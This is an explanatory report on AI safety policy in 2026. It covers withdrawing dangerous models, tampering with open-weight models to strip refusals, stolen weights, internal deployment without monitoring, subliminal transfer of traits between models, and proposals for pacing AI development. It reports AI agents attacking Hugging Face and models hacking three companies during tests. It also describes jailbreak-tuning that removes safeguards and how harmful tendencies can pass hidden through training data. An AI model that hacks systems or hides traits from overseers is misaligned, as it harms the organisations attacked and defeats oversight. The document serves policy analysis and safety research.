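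Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The shutdown therefore probably prevented little harm, but it showed that a developer can disable a very widely used model within about a day and restore it with an extra safeguard.

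A voluntary withdrawal can take much longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it (Small, 2026). Critics considered the model dangerously sycophantic, and several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioned it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate it themselves. OpenAI left the model available for the time being to businesses that used it through the API.

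Neither case involved a developer withdrawing a model because it had decided for itself that its safety evidence was too weak. OpenAI did make that decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but before releasing it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No customers depended on the model yet, which must have made the decision easier.

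### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. It also lists this permanence as a benefit, since users can build on a model that its provider can't change or discontinue. If the developer later publishes a safer version, people who want the dangerous one will still keep it.

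The only safeguards that go with a released or copied model are those in its weights, and further training can remove them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. It kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, because a model that answers dangerous questions poses little threat if it has lost the knowledge to answer them correctly.

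They rated the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the models complied. They could push all 21 models above 0.74, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The most effective method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the rating measures willingness to comply more than usefulness to a criminal. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to publish a dangerous model with refusals that survive tampering.

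Reports of new defences tend to be too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

Filtering the original training data works better, but it can't help with a model that is already public. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues report that the models they trained on filtered data appear to withstand more fine-tuning by attackers than any earlier work had tried.

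How soon an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one depends on how far open models trail. AISI estimated in July 2026 that they were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has widened again. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May.

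Defenders can use those months to fix their systems, but the research needed for worst-case assurance takes much longer. In the earlier timing example, the assurance arrived 35 months after models became dangerous. With a lag of 6 to 7 months, dangerous open-weight models would have been circulating for more than two years by then, and nobody could add the assurance to copies already downloaded.

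People who favour open weights reply that defenders need strong models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is fairly strong for software that its owners can update quickly, but much weaker for biological weapons, because there may be nothing to update against them.

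### Stolen weights

A stolen copy of a model is as permanent as a published one, and in some ways more dangerous. It may be the best model in the world, so defenders get no 6-month lag in which to prepare, and they may not know that anyone has it.

Stolen weights also come without any safeguards that run on the developer's servers. Fable 5 relies heavily on separate classifiers to block hacking requests, so its weights alone would give a thief roughly what Anthropic offered only to selected partners as Mythos 5. A stolen helpful-only version would refuse almost nothing.

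A thief may keep a stolen model secret, which limits how many people can misuse it, and running a very large model takes expensive hardware. These limits offer little reassurance if the thief is a government.

Withdrawing the model after a theft could make matters worse, because the developer's customers, including people who defend networks, would lose access while the thief kept it. Nearly all the useful work therefore has to be done before the theft, by securing the model, and RAND thinks nobody can yet do that well enough to stop the most capable states.

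### Internal deployment

Withholding a model from the public prevents most outside misuse but gives little protection from the model itself. An agent inside an AI company may be able to edit the company's code, run experiments and prepare training data, which a public chatbot normally can't do.

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought that switching off protections against hacking and doing too little red-teaming might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't name any. He also doubted that the evaluations companies publish before a release reflect how they have actually used the model.

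OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted running models without the monitoring and classifiers used on their public versions. OpenAI did this before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic was doing it when its models hacked three companies during tests. Both admissions concern tests of hacking, so they are weaker evidence about the agents that write ordinary code for each company.

Some people at the companies would like to keep the strongest future models internal and perhaps sell only their output. An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a good answer to this idea. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

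Outsiders have few ways to check how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned they are. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access like that of employees so that they can examine these things continuously. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that nobody outside the company uses. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in regulation, including controls on internal deployment and stronger safeguards for "irreversible release".

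A company that discovers a problem with a model may still struggle to undo the model's work. If its agents made 2,000 code changes a week for six months, a team carefully re-examining 100 changes a day would need about two years to get through all 52,000. By then the company would probably have trained several new models with the suspect code, which is one argument for a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally.

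### Traits that pass to a successor

Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. If an old model flatters its users, the new model may learn to do the same. Filtering can remove flaws that a reader would notice, but some traits can pass to the new model through data that appears unrelated to them.

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits by training on seemingly unrelated output. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls far more often than before. Hughes reported for Live Science that harmful tendencies could pass in the same way. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from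 the same base model.

A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where the small change δ produces the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix describing how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. One step of training the student to match the teacher, with step size η, moves its parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

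δ·(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the data is about. If the two had started from different parameters, their outputs would not differ by Jδ and the argument would fail.

Experiments have since shown how the trait passes from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. When they removed the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which explains why the numbers pass on little of the trait to a student from another model family.

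The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when its prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without such instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same limits apply there.

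Later results suggest that the effect is harder to test for, but perhaps easier to find in the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different, related one, so an auditor who looks only for the teacher's known flaw might miss it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) showed that when an image generator used the student to interpret prompts, an animal preference the student had learned from numbers could change the images. They also identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. These traits were simple preferences, though, and according to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own study. A disposition to sabotage research might spread less easily, or be harder to recognise.

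For a developer planning a successor, a flawed model that writes bad training examples or rewards bad answers when scoring them is probably a bigger worry than subliminal transmission. Bad examples and bad scores can pass on flaws even if the two models don't share a base. Starting from fresh weights should block most subliminal transmission, but it won't prevent this if the old model still supplies the data and the scores.

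### Which late adoptions are recoverable

A developer can recover from switching late to worst-case assurance if it controls every copy of the model and can trace what the model has affected. A hosted chatbot often comes close to meeting these conditions, if it hasn't already done irreversible harm. An internal model does too, if the company has limited its permissions and kept good records. Without those records, the company may also have to discard later models, and won't know how many. A developer can't recall published or stolen weights, so later discoveries about alignment won't fix those copies.

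A sceptic can accept all this and reply, with good reason, that current models are too weak for it to be catastrophic. Mills's sources say that even the companies' internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Old open-weight models have circulated for years, and society has coped. If today's models couldn't cause a catastrophe even when somebody deliberately misused them, the missing assurance would matter little for those copies.

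The reply is less convincing for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. That is serious but not catastrophic. But OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, had reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls "Critical". If the 6-to-7-month lag holds, an open-weight model with similar ability will appear around March or April 2027. It could take longer, since AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps so quickly.

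The sceptic is probably right about most of the weights already in circulation, but has to make the argument again for each new release. The argument is also less reassuring about internal models, because a weak model with a hidden flaw can help train a stronger one.

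## Buying time after a late start

A developer that started work on worst-case assurance too late can still slow the growth of its models' capabilities while the research catches up. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to pace the US frontier*. By the end of November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had published proposals.

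Dario Amodei argued for slowing down in two essays. His reasons in September were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In the same essay, he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

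In the November essay, Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals.

### Waiting periods

Companies have used AI for years to filter training data and speed up calculations, and few people object. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any person understanding how. Amodei proposes separating these cases with a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

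*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed design for such a delay. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff may use that version only for safety testing. They may continue training it, because a ban would encourage the company to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to stop another model already doing damage. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.

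The AI Futures Project has modelled how much such waits would delay automation. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. If it kept to that wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the first milestone would come about 2 weeks later and the second about 4 weeks later.

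These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay would be shorter if a company could immediately use slightly improved versions of a model that had already completed its wait.

### Why a pretraining pause buys only days

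Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

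The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power and research labour. AI supplies a growing share of the labour, so better AI speeds up the research, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. When progress is rapid, the main bottleneck is computing power for experiments. This research continues during a pretraining pause, and the developer can use its results when training resumes.

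A simplified calculation shows how the lost time shrinks. The pause costs the developer 42 days of training at its present efficiency. Suppose that by the time models approach the dangerous level, better algorithms and more computing power have made each day of training K times as productive. The developer can then make up the lost training in about

42/K days

If K is 10, the pause delays the dangerous level by about four days, and if K is 20, by about two. But if the next training run would have produced a dangerous model, K is close to 1 and the delay is nearly the full six weeks. The calculation doesn't include the loss of the postponed model's help to researchers, which lengthens the delay, or any extra experiments the company runs on the idle chips, which shorten it.

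Six weeks may still be enough for the work Anthropic intended. Better security protects the weights no matter how quickly capabilities catch up, and the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, as one of StanislavKrym's commenters points out.

### Capping research compute

If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting the computing power available for them should slow progress much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company spend at most 15% of its computing power on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

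Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and trains on another 2% that it uses to serve customers. Reducing that 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule holds in reverse, a 4.4-fold cut makes it about 2.8 times as slow. A six-and-a-half-month explosion would then take about 18 months, a delay close to the year that Larsen and Dean estimate. The rule is uncertain, however. In one version of the project's model, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 3.5 to 8, with 80% confidence, so the delay in this example could be about 8 to 18 months.

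Recent evidence from Anthropic gives the cap some support. METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied with experiments. Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

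labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, a 4.4-fold cut in computing power would roughly halve the speed. But AIs that do research also run on that computing power, so the cap would reduce labour too.

A cap is only useful if outsiders can check it. Under the proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them. A company could most obviously cheat by labeling capabilities research as safety research, and a lot of work is both. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the longer version on their website that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the cap. Nobody has tried this at an AI company, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

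A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has more effect in the long run. Mainly for this reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the two if politically feasible. It rates caps alone as about as good as lags alone, or slightly better. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers restricting the internal use of models.

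### Comparing the delays with the lead times

In the earlier timing example, the assurance was 35 months late with 36 months of research and 95 months late with a lead time of eight years. The table subtracts each modelled delay from these figures. The estimates refer to slightly different milestones, so the comparison is rough.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Lateness with 36 months of research | Lateness with eight years of research |
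|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35 months | 95 months |
| Six-week pretraining pause | 2–3 days | 34.9 months | 94.9 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | 34.5 months | 94.5 months |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 33 months | 93 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | About a year | 23 months | 83 months |

Slower growth in computing power would not close the gap either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. In the example, capability would then double every 10 months instead of every 5, and the assurance would still be 30 months late.

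The same measures look much better if the research is already finished. At the latest doubling time, a finished method arrived about 12 days late, so even Anthropic's 14-day wait would be just long enough. In the original example, a method that required a newly trained model arrived five months late, which a one-year delay would cover but a two-month delay would not.

A year would also meet the lower end of Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" of experiments on current models. These measures could allow time to install a known safeguard or fix failures found in tests, but they fall far short of the years that worst-case assurance probably needs. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

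### Safety-case gates

A safety-case gate blocks a model until its developer has argued convincingly that it won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. A strictly enforced gate would delay the model for as long as the assurance took, whether three months or ten years, while a fixed wait would end on schedule even if the model were dangerous.

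Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that a gate would work this way. The paper compares it to planning to brake only near a cliff, which is unwise if the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. By the time an argument fails, the company has nearly built a dangerous model, and thieves could steal the weights or algorithms even if the company never deploys it. A late stop also leaves governments little time to negotiate. A company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, gives rivals a better reason to believe it.

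Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. The companies would then carry on much as before, but with official approval. They might also run fewer hacking tests, since a bad result could block a release.

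The objection that a gate acts too late is weaker if the gate also covers training and internal use, which Amodei would let the government block along with public releases. The objection about missing arguments is much harder to answer, because passing the gate requires an argument that worst-case research has not yet produced. Auditors would have to either stop development for an unknown number of years or accept something weaker.

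Safety engineers also object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. In those industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. But AI safety cases mostly cover whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour.

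Feakins and colleagues also find basic mistakes in how AI researchers construct the arguments. One published example cites test evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but never explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to confirm a decision already made. They still think safety cases could work for AI if developers used them to identify hazards before training and changed the design in response. That would help with future models, but it would come too late for a dangerous model that a developer already has.

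The best defence of gates is that they give companies a reason to choose safer algorithms. An algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient might let a company continue under a limit on risk, but the company would gain nothing by choosing it under a fixed cap. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues described a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. Such a limit would also allow progress whenever the safety case was strong, which would give researchers more time with capable models to help them. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would still add up to about 11% over a year.

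They acknowledge that such a system needs more preparation than a cap and is easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. They would start with simpler rules, such as reserving at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. Westover, writing on the same group's blog, also wants fixed limits now while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. So within the AI Futures Project, the disagreement is mostly about timing. Amodei disagrees more deeply, since he would rather block models that lack adequate safety measures than cap research compute.

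### Perplexity limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise in steps as people grow more confident in safety measures and as human capabilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

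Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N word-pieces and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N. The average loss is

loss = −(1/N)·(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e^loss. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one tenth, its perplexity would be 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better.

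*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity as the measure because most other AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Perplexity also avoids part of the elicitation problem, because testers can measure it on a pretrained model without finding the best prompts or tools. Companies would promise not to pass an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would still have to decide what "well enough" means, so the proposal shares the main weakness of safety-case gates.

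Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system of pacing would need to mitigate. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could keep improving its models in that stage without passing a limit on loss.

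Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. It compares open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, lengthening a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 7. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

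### The case against slowing

Slowing AI development could delay its medical benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying that work by a year would lead to a great many deaths. This is a strong argument against slowing down for a small or doubtful gain in safety, but a weaker one if not slowing down carries a serious risk of human extinction. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) observes that some opponents of restraint admit there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down. He says their plan amounts to letting everyone die in those cases. He favors at least building the ability to stop, in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

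Rivals may not slow down. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay could use up the whole lead if China kept its present pace. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, and Westover expects them to slow down too if the US does. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more as AI does more of the research. This suggests the US could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but it doesn't show that the US could wait eight years alone.

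An international agreement could last longer, but it would be hard to enforce. Carlsmith notes that inspectors can track large collections of chips much more easily than new algorithms. As algorithms improve, any hidden chips become more useful. An agreement might also concentrate power in a few governments or companies. Countries that jointly judged whether a model was safe might have to share secrets about how to build it.

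A pause may also come at the wrong time, and Amodei thinks one in 2023 would have. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a related argument for flexible limits on research compute and a tax on deploying more capable models. These would lengthen the period when models are most useful to study, whereas a pause may use up the available time before that period begins. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position.

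Resuming AI development after a pause could be more dangerous if computing power builds up in the meantime. Forethought considers the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much computing power. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, assuming each tenfold increase in computing power makes it five times faster. A long pause would need to limit chips as well as software to avoid this.

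Developers could also do more safety research without slowing capabilities by diverting computing power from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which doing this early leaves the arrival dates of capabilities unchanged and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on how readily computing power produces safety knowledge. Extra computing power seems more likely to help experiments on existing models than worst-case theory, where some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished.
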